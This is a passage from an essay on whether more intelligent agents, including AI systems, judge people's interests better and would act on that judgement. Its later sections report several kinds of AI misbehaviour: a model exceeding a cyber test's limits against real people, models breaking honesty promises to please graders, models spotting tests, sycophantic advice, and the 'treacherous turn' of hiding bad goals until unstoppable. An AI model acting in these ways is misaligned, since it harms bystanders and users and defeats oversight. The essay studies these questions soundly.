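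Murphy and Hall found a higher correlation when participants only heard a voice (0.27) than when they had both sound and pictures (0.18). They warn that one popular test, which uses sound and pictures and has little relation to intelligence, may explain the difference, so it may not show that intelligence matters more when people have less information. Later research on recognising emotions, with 133 samples, found the same average correlation of 0.19 but the opposite pattern, in which intelligence mattered more when people could see and hear everything at once.

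Recognising that a stranger is frightened is only a small part of judging her interests, since her fear may or may not be justified.

### Reasoning about one's own life, and with something at stake

In *A Route to Well-Being*, Grossmann, Na and colleagues (2013) found no relation between intelligence and well-being among about 240 adults in Michigan. If intelligent people were good judges of interests in general, one might expect them to manage their own lives especially well. Participants also read about conflicts between groups and between individuals and predicted how each would unfold. Raters scored the answers for wise reasoning, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other points of view and looking for compromise. People who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, even after the researchers controlled for verbal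 ability, social class and personality.

This counts against a simple version of the inference, but only indirectly. Happy people with good relationships may find it easier to be fair-minded about a quarrel, and well-being depends on much besides good judgement. *Looking Beyond Linear* describes another measure of wisdom, an interview developed by Mickler and Staudinger that scores people's insight into themselves and their own lives. Those scores, by contrast, did not correlate with well-being.

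People who can reason well also may not do so when they would prefer a particular answer. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) showed American adults the results of an imaginary experiment on a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, the rash improved in 223 and got worse in 75. Among those who did not, it improved in 107 and got worse in 21. The cream seems to do harm, because 75 percent of its users improved, compared with 84 percent of the others. Many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works, but people who were better with numbers were more likely to notice that it seems to do harm.

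Other participants saw the same kind of figures, but labeled as showing how crime had changed in cities that did or did not ban carrying concealed handguns. Partisans were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their side, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. The highly numerate seem to have done the harder calculation mainly when the easy answer was unwelcome. Persson and colleagues (2021) ran a preregistered replication and did not find that the gap grew with numeracy, so it is doubtful that skill makes this bias worse. Still, neither study gives much reason to expect skill to remove it. For example, an oncologist who has spent twenty years developing a drug may be very good at finding flaws in the studies that make it look bad.

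*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reports a survey of several hundred American professors. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the rest, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The ethicists were also no better at answering emails that appeared to come from students.

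The survey measured ethicists' conduct and their views about right and wrong, so it provides little evidence about how well they judge interests. They may have been right about the ethics of eating meat and still eaten it. The survey does suggest that years of studying ethics can change what people believe without much changing what they do, which is a problem for anyone who expects an adviser to act on its judgement.

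### Beyond the human range

People differ in intelligence far less than a superintelligence would differ from any of them. If the relation that Murphy and Hall found is linear, someone three standard deviations above average in intelligence (roughly one person in 740) would be expected to read strangers better than about 72 percent of people. Nobody has data from much further up, and there is no good reason to assume that the relation stays linear there. A far more intelligent agent might notice patterns in faces and voices that no human could detect. It might also reach a limit quickly, because a short video contains limited information about the person in it.

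Human judges can also ask what they would want themselves, a shortcut that a superintelligence might lack. When Batteux and colleagues asked people to predict their partner's choices, the predictions were on average almost the same as the choices people made for themselves. This shortcut often works because most people dread pain and helplessness in much the same way. An agent with no body and no fear of death could not learn much about the music teacher by asking what it would want in her place. It would have to rely on what she and other people had said and done.

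## How well do AI systems judge people's interests?

Current AI systems already work from what people have said and done. Researchers have tested them on three tasks: predicting what people want, predicting how well people's lives are going, and giving advice that improves people's lives. A system can do well at one task and badly at another. It might correctly predict that the music teacher will refuse chemotherapy but have no basis for judging whether refusing is good for her. It might also estimate her life satisfaction from her income and health but be unable to suggest how to improve it.

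### Predicting what patients would choose

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (NEJM AI, 2025) describes the first prototype of a machine-learning system for predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak for themselves. Its developers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version of the system used only demographic data, another used the kind of information that hospitals keep in health records, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The most accurate version was right 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as human surrogates usually are.

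This success owes little to general intelligence. The prototype can only find patterns in survey answers, but it beat people who knew the person well and were more intelligent by any ordinary standard. Relevant data made up for being less intelligent and not knowing the person, as it did for the simple rule that Shalowitz and colleagues tested. How impressive the prototype's score is depends on how often guessing the more popular answer would have been right, which is also true of the surrogates' scores for stroke treatment.

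In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a system that would learn mainly from the individual patient. They describe S, a 26-year-old woman with severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on surveys might find that most young women like her would refuse it. The personalised version would start with a large language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text. Developers would then train it further on text by or about S, such as emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. The personalised model might predict that S, unlike most of those women, would want the feeding to continue.

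Other ethicists raised many objections. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worried that even a fine-tuned model could fall back on the most common views in its original training data, even if the patient had held the opposite view. They also argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the patient's own reasons, which they thought a language model could not do.

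Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that developers can control how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, so only experiments can show whether it would fall back on common views. They point out that Starke and Jox later developed the NEJM AI prototype themselves, though it uses different methods. They also argue that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment helps even if nobody knows his reasons. A model could also give his relatives evidence to weigh, such as an old email saying he would never want to live without being able to communicate. That evidence would matter even more to someone judging his interests, because the email might show that he had misunderstood what such a life is like. In that case, a correct prediction of his wishes might still lead to a decision that was bad for him.

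Some critics doubted the data because people present a flattering version of themselves on social media and patients are often poor at predicting their own future preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they plan their future care in the traditional way. They add that if poor predictions were a reason to reject the new system, they would also be a reason to ignore advance directives, the written instructions some people leave for their doctors. These are good replies to anyone who prefers the existing methods, but the system could still repeat patients' mistakes about what will be good for them.

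Under the original proposal, the predictor would need to be only somewhat more accurate than human surrogates. Several critics wanted a higher standard, especially if doctors were going to use the predictor to question relatives' judgement or settle disputes between them. Earp and colleagues now concede that the case for building it is strongest if it is much more accurate than surrogates. They suggest testing it the way researchers test surrogates, on people who can still say what they want.

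### AI simulations of individuals

One reason for their optimism is an earlier study that used two-hour interviews to build AI simulations of more than 1,000 people, with an accuracy of about 85 percent. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this figure is relative to how consistently people answer the same questions twice. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, a simulation with a relative accuracy of 85 percent would match only 68 percent of their answers.

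Peng and colleagues ran a harder test with a group of Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, finances and other matters. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, on topics ranging from privacy to luxury shopping. They then gave the language model GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and asked it to answer the new questions as that person would.

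The table shows the average results. Closeness is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's range, so an answer that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Correlation measures how well the simulations captured differences between people.

| Information about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers chosen at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, with answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.080 |
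| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Demographic facts and all earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Predictions based on hundreds of answers about a person's life and character were almost no closer to the truth than predictions based on 14 demographic facts, but the answers did help to rank people. Suppose two people with the same demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while one based on their hundreds of answers might answer 3 and 5. Both simulations are off by one point for each person, but only the second puts them in the right order. The ranking was still weak, with a correlation about as low as the one Murphy and Hall found between intelligence and skill at reading strangers.

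These results support Starke and Jox's first worry. The simulations' answers were closer to those of the model given no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. They also varied less than people's real answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' earlier answers, but the ordinary version did better overall. The fine-tuned model learned from the whole group, so one fine-tuned on a single patient's emails might behave differently.

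The data may be part of the problem. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model separately for each outcome, using real answers from up to 650 of the participants, and the correlation between its predictions and the remaining participants' answers stayed below 0.29. So answers to the 500 questions may contain little information about, for example, whether someone would share a particular news article. A more intelligent system might predict better than this model did from the same answers, but it would still be limited by the information in them.

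Simulations do better when the new questions resemble the old ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) used a long-running German household survey to simulate 500 people and tested the simulations on 183 questions held back from the same survey. The best version was right 78.8 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.59. But a good average can be misleading. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict personality scores from text people had written, and found that many models achieved low average errors by predicting scores close to what is typical. Such a model, like the simple rule for predicting treatment choices, would be least reliable for unusual people.

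### Predicting how satisfied people are

To predict a person's well-being, a system needs to know which circumstances make lives go better. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries. Each model received facts about a person, such as income, health, education and how much freedom the person felt they had, and predicted how satisfied the person was with life on a ten-point scale. The two best models were off by 1.57 points on average and the worst by 1.80. Linear regression, a standard statistical method that adds up the facts with a fixed weight for each, was off by 1.37. The gap between regression and the worst model, 0.43 points, is about the size of the effect that losing a job or getting married has on life satisfaction.

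Regression had an advantage because the researchers set its weights using other people's answers to the same survey, while the language models relied on what they had learned in general training. The result is weak evidence about how well the models reason, but it shows that a very simple method with the right data can beat a far more versatile system without it. The four models were also fairly small and dated from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o mini.

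The errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. Any method that keeps its predictions near the average will do badly at the extremes, and regression had the same problem to a lesser degree. This still matters if people use such predictions to decide whom to help, because they were least reliable for those whose lives were going worst.

All four models also underestimated how much income and a sense of freedom matter to people's satisfaction, and overestimated the harm from unemployment and poor health. Three of the four predicted that education makes people much more satisfied, although it makes little difference once income, work and marriage are taken into account. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that the models learned these ideas from public discussion, in which people often treat education as a mark of success.

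The models underestimated how much satisfaction differs between countries. Among people in similar circumstances, Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians were unusually satisfied, while Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans were unusually dissatisfied. Satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models mostly predicted differences of no more than half a point, even though their input included where each person lived. Their errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which presumably contribute less of the text that models are trained on. Giving a model research findings from such countries improved its predictions but did not close the gap.

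In another experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models invented research findings, such as that listening to unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion had opposite effects on life satisfaction. They then asked about people whose descriptions were worded somewhere between the two. Three of the models gave predictions that also fell in between, though the invented research had not covered those cases. The researchers conclude that the models were relying on similarity of language instead of understanding. That may be too harsh, since a person who knew nothing else about unicorn voices might have guessed the same way. But relying on similar wording would be risky with real people, because two treatments may sound alike in a medical summary and have very different effects on a cellist's hands.

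Better predictions of this kind would not necessarily lead to better advice. If married people are more satisfied on average, a system can use that fact to predict someone's satisfaction, but it doesn't follow that a particular single person would be better off married. To advise that person, the system would have to predict how marriage would change their life.

### Giving advice that helps

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether AI advice makes people better off. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them talked to GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A control group talked to it about their hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of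 those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 percent of the control group.

Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group, perhaps because the problem was on their minds. By the follow-up the difference was gone, and well-being in both groups was roughly where it had started.

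The advice may still have been useful. The trial could not compare AI advice with none, because every group had a conversation and even the control group received advice. Good career advice might also take longer than three weeks to help. But if a single conversation about a serious problem often helped people a lot, the trial should have shown some sign of it.

People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was also true in the control group. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

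When GPT-4o had access to participants' personal details and questionnaire answers, 77.7 percent of them followed its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it did not. Participants whose details it had also had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up, but no higher than the control group's. Participants were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones. The fact that people are willing to take advice is therefore poor evidence that the adviser understands their interests.

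Unlike the trial, *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human advisers. GPT-4o and a newer model, GPT-5, replied to 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, rated the replies without being told who had written them. They preferred both models' replies to the most popular human ones, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. But the raters were judging how good the advice looked, and the study did not measure what happened to people who took it. Replies from strangers on a forum are also a low standard compared with advice from a friend who knows the person.

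Advice that people like can be bad for them. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a 2026 study in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 language models on questions about personal conflicts. The models took the user's side 49 percent more often than people did, so if people sided with the user 40 percent of the time, the models would do so about 60 percent of the time. The researchers then had more than 2,400 participants discuss conflicts with either a flattering or a less flattering AI system. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. Participants rated the two kinds of system as equally objective.

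Many of the test cases came from a forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. That is a moral question, so a model that disagreed with the readers had not necessarily misjudged anyone's interests. Still, people usually have an interest in keeping their friends, and someone who won't apologise can lose them. The models probably didn't flatter people for lack of ability, since Cheng's team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

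Financial advice is easier to score, because economists have standard models of how people should save and spend over a lifetime. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) describes a study by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues, who asked 1,000 people to write requests for advice about saving and investing. The researchers put these requests to two language models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on behalf of simulated people whose finances they followed from age 22 to 90. By following the advice, the simulated people came closer than real people do to the standard set by the economic models. They saved more while working, invested in a wide range of shares, and moved towards safer assets after 45. The AI systems did less well at adjusting spending after a change in income, and they advised retired people to draw down their savings too slowly.

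The quality of the advice depended on who asked for it. Requests from people who knew little about finance led to about 4 percent less wealth at age 60 than requests from people who knew a lot, even with the same income and investment returns. Requests from women also led to about 4 percent less than requests from men. Roughly two-thirds of the gap between women and men came from how the women wrote their requests, and the rest came from the models recommending fewer shares to people who said they were women. The researchers note that this may have been a reasonable guess about women's preferences or circumstances, or a bias learned from the training data. A good adviser would have asked each woman how much risk she wanted to take.

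These results are encouraging about means, but the economic models assume that people want fairly steady spending throughout their lives. The music teacher might reasonably want to spend more now that she has cancer, and an adviser that did not know about her illness would tell her to save. The simulation also assumed that everyone would follow the AI system's advice, so it could not show how real people would have fared.

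### Do more capable models judge better?

If greater intelligence improves judgement of people's interests, more capable models should do better at these tasks, and larger models often do. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 11 models predict individuals' answers to questions about politics, immigration and religion. Within one family of models, larger ones were generally more accurate and gained more from extra information about each person. But which facts a model had mattered more than how many it had. The most informative fifth of the facts held about half of the useful information.

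*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the way a group's answers would divide. A score of 0 meant doing no better than assuming that every answer was equally popular, and 100 meant a perfect prediction. Larger models scored steadily higher, but the best model reached only 40.8. Among eight models, these scores correlated strongly with scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects (0.94), and much less with scores in competition mathematics (0.48). The sample is small, but it suggests that broad knowledge helps more in predicting people than skill at hard puzzles does.

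Letting a model reason for longer has made little difference to how well it judges people's interests, though it helps a great deal in mathematics. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the best model's score fell slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, with extra time to reason. Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit either. In *Synthetic Personalities*, longer reasoning improved how well the simulations ranked people but not how often they were right.

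Newer models have not reliably beaten older ones. Peng and colleagues repeated their simulations with several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the older GPT-4.1 did best overall. In Kumar and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's advice was rated better than GPT-5's on everything except flattery. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) compared how well 12 models reproduced the results of published research on how people handle privacy and online security. GPT-4.1 came last with 50 points out of 100, while its smaller and cheaper version, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored 61. The GPT-5 models averaged about three points more than the GPT-4.1 models.

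None of these comparisons isolates the effect of capability. A newer model differs from an older one in its training data, its tone and how its developers have taught it to treat users, any of which could affect its advice. Comparisons between larger and smaller models in the same family come closest, but larger models also retain more facts, so their advantage may come from knowledge rather than better reasoning. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A better test, which no published study appears to have run, would give models of different ability the same information about each person and the same training in how to advise, and then follow the people who took their advice.

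A lower score on some of these tests might be a sign of better judgement. Peng and colleagues found that their simulations answered factual questions more accurately than the people they represented, and avoided some common errors. For example, shoppers are more likely to choose a jacket if the shop also displays a slightly worse one at the same price, but the simulations were not swayed by this. A simulation that ignores the worse jacket fails to predict what the shopper will buy, but may pick the jacket that suits the shopper better. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that such systems may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies of people.

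However, some of the differences were not obviously improvements. The simulated participants were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the real ones were, and regarded targeted online advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. The real participants might have agreed if they had known more, or the model's training might have biased its answers toward these opinions regardless of whom it was simulating. Researchers could test this by giving the real participants the relevant information and asking them again.

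## Would a more intelligent agent act on what it knew to be good for us, and could we tell?

An adviser could judge a person's interests perfectly and still not use that judgement for the person's benefit. Suppose a man who sells fake cures phones a music teacher with cancer soon after her diagnosis. He listens well, and within an hour he has worked out that she fears losing the ability to play the cello more than she fears dying. So he offers her herbal injections that he says will shrink the tumour without harming her fingers. A friend with the same insight would have helped her decide what to ask her oncologist. A less perceptive fraudster would have promised her a longer life, and she probably would have bought nothing.

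A fraudster knows that his victim would be better off keeping her savings. His good judgement makes him more dangerous, because he doesn't care what happens to her. People may be more likely to overlook this in machines than in salesmen. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that better-performing AI systems will also be safer and more moral.

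### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that a more intelligent agent would not necessarily act on what it knew to be good for us. According to his orthogonality thesis, an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and a highly intelligent agent could use that skill only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

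If we instead defined intelligence to include good values, a machine that planned superbly without them would not count as intelligent, but it would be just as possible and dangerous.

Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Similarly, an adviser that believed chemotherapy would be bad for the teacher would tell her so only if it wanted her to do well, or wanted something else that honesty would bring, such as a good reputation.

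Many philosophers think Hume was wrong and that moral beliefs can motivate people directly. Bostrom thinks his orthogonality thesis could still be true. An agent's other desires might outweigh its moral beliefs, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring any. It might also have nothing like human beliefs and desires. *Superintelligence 9*, a post from an online reading group, quotes legal scholar John Danaher's assessment of these replies. Danaher expects people who believe in objective moral facts to answer that knowledge of those facts would outweigh any other desire. He finds it harder to rule out an intelligent agent that never acquires moral beliefs. He is unsure who is right, but thinks the risks are serious enough that people should act as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

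### Petersen's argument that complex goals lead to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that a superintelligence might reason its way to good goals. He imagines a machine whose owners want it to make as many paperclips as possible. They could not fully specify this goal in its program, because they would have to settle endless questions in advance, such as whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if there is no paper left to hold. The machine would therefore have to work out part of its goal for itself.

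If Hume was right, it is hard to see how a machine could learn a better final goal. Any reason to revise its final goal would come from some deeper goal, which must have been its real final goal all along. Without a reason, the change would be arbitrary and the machine would have learned nothing. Petersen's solution is that the machine could look for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. People seem to do something similar. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, we think he has found a better goal rather than merely switched goals.

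Petersen then argues that a machine looking for this kind of coherence would arrive at ethics:

1. **It would have to cooperate with its future selves.** The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. Sharon Street, another philosopher, describes how badly this would go for a woman she calls Hortense. To save a little on anaesthetic, Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes, so she must hire thugs to drag her there.
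2. **It would see no sharp line between itself and its successors.** Software can copy and alter itself, so a machine might not be able to say whether the one that finishes a job is the one that planned it.
3. **It would take its designers' purposes into account.** It expects its successors to carry on its projects, and it is itself carrying on a project of the people who built it. It could guess that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, and would therefore make useful ones.
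4. **It would extend this to everyone.** The designers' goals are bound up with other people's, again without a sharp line. The machine would end up trying to reconcile all these goals, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is plausible for a machine that is trying to find out what its designers meant, but the fourth is much weaker. A translator may study an author's whole life to get one sentence right without adopting the author's goals, let alone those of the author's neighbours. Petersen also mentions that Allan Gibbard objected to a related argument on the grounds that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

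Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. He points out that a chain of plausible claims is much less plausible than any one of them. For example, six independent claims that each have an 82 percent chance of being true have about a 30 percent chance of all being true. He also makes an exception for simple goals. If the owners could specify a paperclip's exact alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to work out, and Petersen thinks we might be in serious trouble.

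### Does moral knowledge motivate?

The philosopher Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) discusses another argument against orthogonality, from the mathematician Olle Häggström. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that people can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would presumably discover what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

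Realism and internalism each have serious support, but relatively few philosophers probably hold both views. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65 percent accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 percent towards internalism. Another 45 percent leaned against internalism, and Dung notes that realists are especially likely to reject it.

Dung accepts a strong form of internalism for the sake of argument but replies that it doesn't support the conclusion. Internalists can accept that a professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound moral advice yet feel no inclination to follow it. They would deny that he sincerely makes moral judgements, perhaps because he uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. Likewise, if a superintelligence declared that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would say only that its declaration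 had not been a genuine moral judgement.

Internalism would also be of limited help to the music teacher. "She would be better off without the drugs" is a judgement about her interests, and the fraudster regularly makes judgements like that without being moved to help. Even if moral judgements motivate, an adviser would also have to judge that it ought to do what is best for her.

Other critics argue that moral ability develops along with general intelligence. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if people can ask whether their goals make sense, a superintelligence could too. In a newsletter summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists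 supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence, since many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice. Those who opposed Hitler on principle also had ordinary human sympathies, which a machine might lack.

Dung replies that these critics confuse the ability to reason about morality with the desire to act on it. A machine might be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no reason to give up that goal, because doing so would normally lead to fewer paperclips. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win and has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might then join the other side.

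But people do change their goals, as Scrooge did. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be biological drives, such as eating and breathing, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, since hunger strikers refuse food for the sake of something they value more. He also suggests, more convincingly, that people and machines are very different, and that a machine's training may fix its goals independently of its reasoning.

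Dung has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system gets a numerical reward for some results and learns to produce more of them. Developers can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because this collects points, though it makes no sense as a way to play. But he leaves open whether every reward could produce broad, real-world competence. If some couldn't, we could infer something about a superintelligence's goals from its abilities.

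Dung's replies show that we can't infer good will from intelligence alone, but not that a superintelligence would probably have bad goals. Its goals would depend on how people build it. Petersen and Railton give reasons to think that some ways of building one would make good goals more likely, but neither shows that intelligence guarantees them.

### Would a superintelligence correct its own mistake?

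A common example in this debate is a machine that is programmed to maximise human pleasure and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, argues that no superintelligence would do this. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable, he says, would know that its concepts are imprecise and its reasoning can go wrong, so it would recognise the plan as a mistake when its programmers protested that they hadn't meant this. A machine willing to ignore such overwhelming evidence of error would probably have done so throughout its development, and would never have become superintelligent.

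Loosemore adds that programmers could require the machine to check its plans with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had worried that such a machine might rewire the programmers' brains to make them say yes. Loosemore asks why it would not have to check with them before doing that.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI safety, answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument by saying that the machine might know what the programmers meant and not care. The drip may be exactly what the machine's goal requires, even though the programmers didn't want it. Suppose a hospital builds an adviser whose only goal is to raise five-year survival. It may understand that the music teacher would hate to lose the cello, and that the hospital would have wanted this to count. It would still press her to take the drugs, and it could use what it knew about her to be more persuasive.

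Bensinger argues that telling the machine to "do what we mean" would not be enough, because programmers have to set its goals before it is intelligent enough to understand the instruction. By the time it could explain what they should have written, it might not want to change its goals.

Loosemore is right about a machine that wants to do what people intended, because it would treat their protests as evidence about its goal, as the machine in Milli and colleagues' model treats orders. But a machine with some other goal could treat the protests as no more than an obstacle to its plan, however much it doubted its own reasoning. Loosemore's checking rule has a similar limit, since it protects people only if the machine's designers succeed in making it follow the rule as they intended.

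Bensinger was thinking of goals that programmers write in code. Developers now train language models instead, and these usually do what users mean, not just what they literally say. This is some evidence that developers can train a machine to act on people's intentions as well as understand them. It doesn't show what the machine would do if its training conflicted with those intentions.

### Two findings from 2026

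During a test of its hacking skills in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the usual safeguards were off, and it exceeded the test's limits in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

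Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often went ahead even when it said, if asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. Mythos 5 seems to have known about the harm and not cared, but it also often convinced itself, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It may have been like a person who can say what is wrong with a plan when a friend asks, but who finds excuses while carrying it out.

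Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They taught some copies that the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work, rewarded finishing tasks while the company's leaders preferred honesty. They taught other copies the reverse. A late version broke a promise to be honest 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 percent. The late version also tended to side with the grader over users on things like coding style.

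These models were unfinished, and further training might have changed them. But the result suggests that training can make a model more capable while also teaching it to please whoever scores it. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model whose goal is a high score will behave identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Good results on ordinary tests therefore don't show which goal a model has.

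### Why good conduct may show less than it seems to

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares this problem to an old dispute about God. Some suffering appears to serve no purpose, such as when a deer dies unseen in a forest fire. Many philosophers treat such suffering as evidence that there is no perfectly good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond our understanding, so we can't infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems so to us.

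Bostrom says something similar about machines. An AI system with bad goals might behave well during testing so that people give it more freedom, and reveal its goals only when nobody could stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn". If this is possible, we can't safely infer that a system is benevolent from its good behavior so far.

Critics of sceptical theism say that it would leave people unable to act. Someone who found a badly injured child tied to a tree would have to wonder whether the child's suffering served some greater good. Danaher thinks Bostrom's argument may have an equally awkward result, since a system clever enough to hide its intentions could also hide its intelligence. For all anyone knew, a self-driving car might already be doing this and waiting to act. Danaher considers two responses without choosing between them. One is that this worry is as absurd as refusing to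 believe the sun will rise tomorrow, and that careful testing remains a reasonable guide. The other is that people should be far more worried than even Bostrom is, because we have little idea what a superintelligence would do.

A record of good advice can be weaker evidence that an adviser cares than it looks, and still be worth something. Imagine 100 advisers. Fifty care about their clients and always advise them well. Forty don't care and make no effort to hide it, so they give good advice only 60 percent of the time. Ten don't care either, but are clever enough to advise well until they have something large to gain. A client picks an adviser at random and gets ten good pieces of advice in a row. Fewer than one in 100 of the careless advisers would manage that, so the chance that this adviser cares rises from 50 to 83 percent. A hundred more good pieces of advice would hardly raise it further,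 because the ten pretenders would give good advice too.

Greater intelligence makes an adviser's record weaker evidence that it cares. If 40 of the 50 uncaring advisers were clever enough to pretend to care, ten good pieces of advice would raise the chance that an adviser cares to only 56 percent.

### How to check someone cleverer than you

A client learns more from an adviser's record if the adviser could have gained by behaving badly and thought nobody would find out. The fraudster might be charming for months, then become hard to reach when the teacher asked for her money back. Højmark and colleagues test models on the same principle. They separate what the grader rewards from what users or developers want, and look at which the model follows. But they found that models sometimes recognise such a test. In one example, a model chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward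 that choice.

Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't work out the combination of a safe can still see whether the door opens. If the adviser says that the drugs leave one patient in three with numb fingers, the teacher can ask how many of the last 60 patients at her hospital were affected. About 20 would fit the prediction, while 45 would be a good reason to doubt it. An adviser could also predict how satisfied each patient would be a year after choosing a treatment, and seal the predictions for someone else to check. This would test its judgement of people's interests, or at least of their satisfaction, without anyone having to follow its reasoning.

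Correct predictions show that an adviser knows something, but not that it will be honest about everything it knows. Fraudsters, for example, predict people very well and use that skill to deceive them. Even someone who accepted Bostrom's principle of deferring to a superintelligence's beliefs would have to rely on the superintelligence's own account of what those beliefs were.

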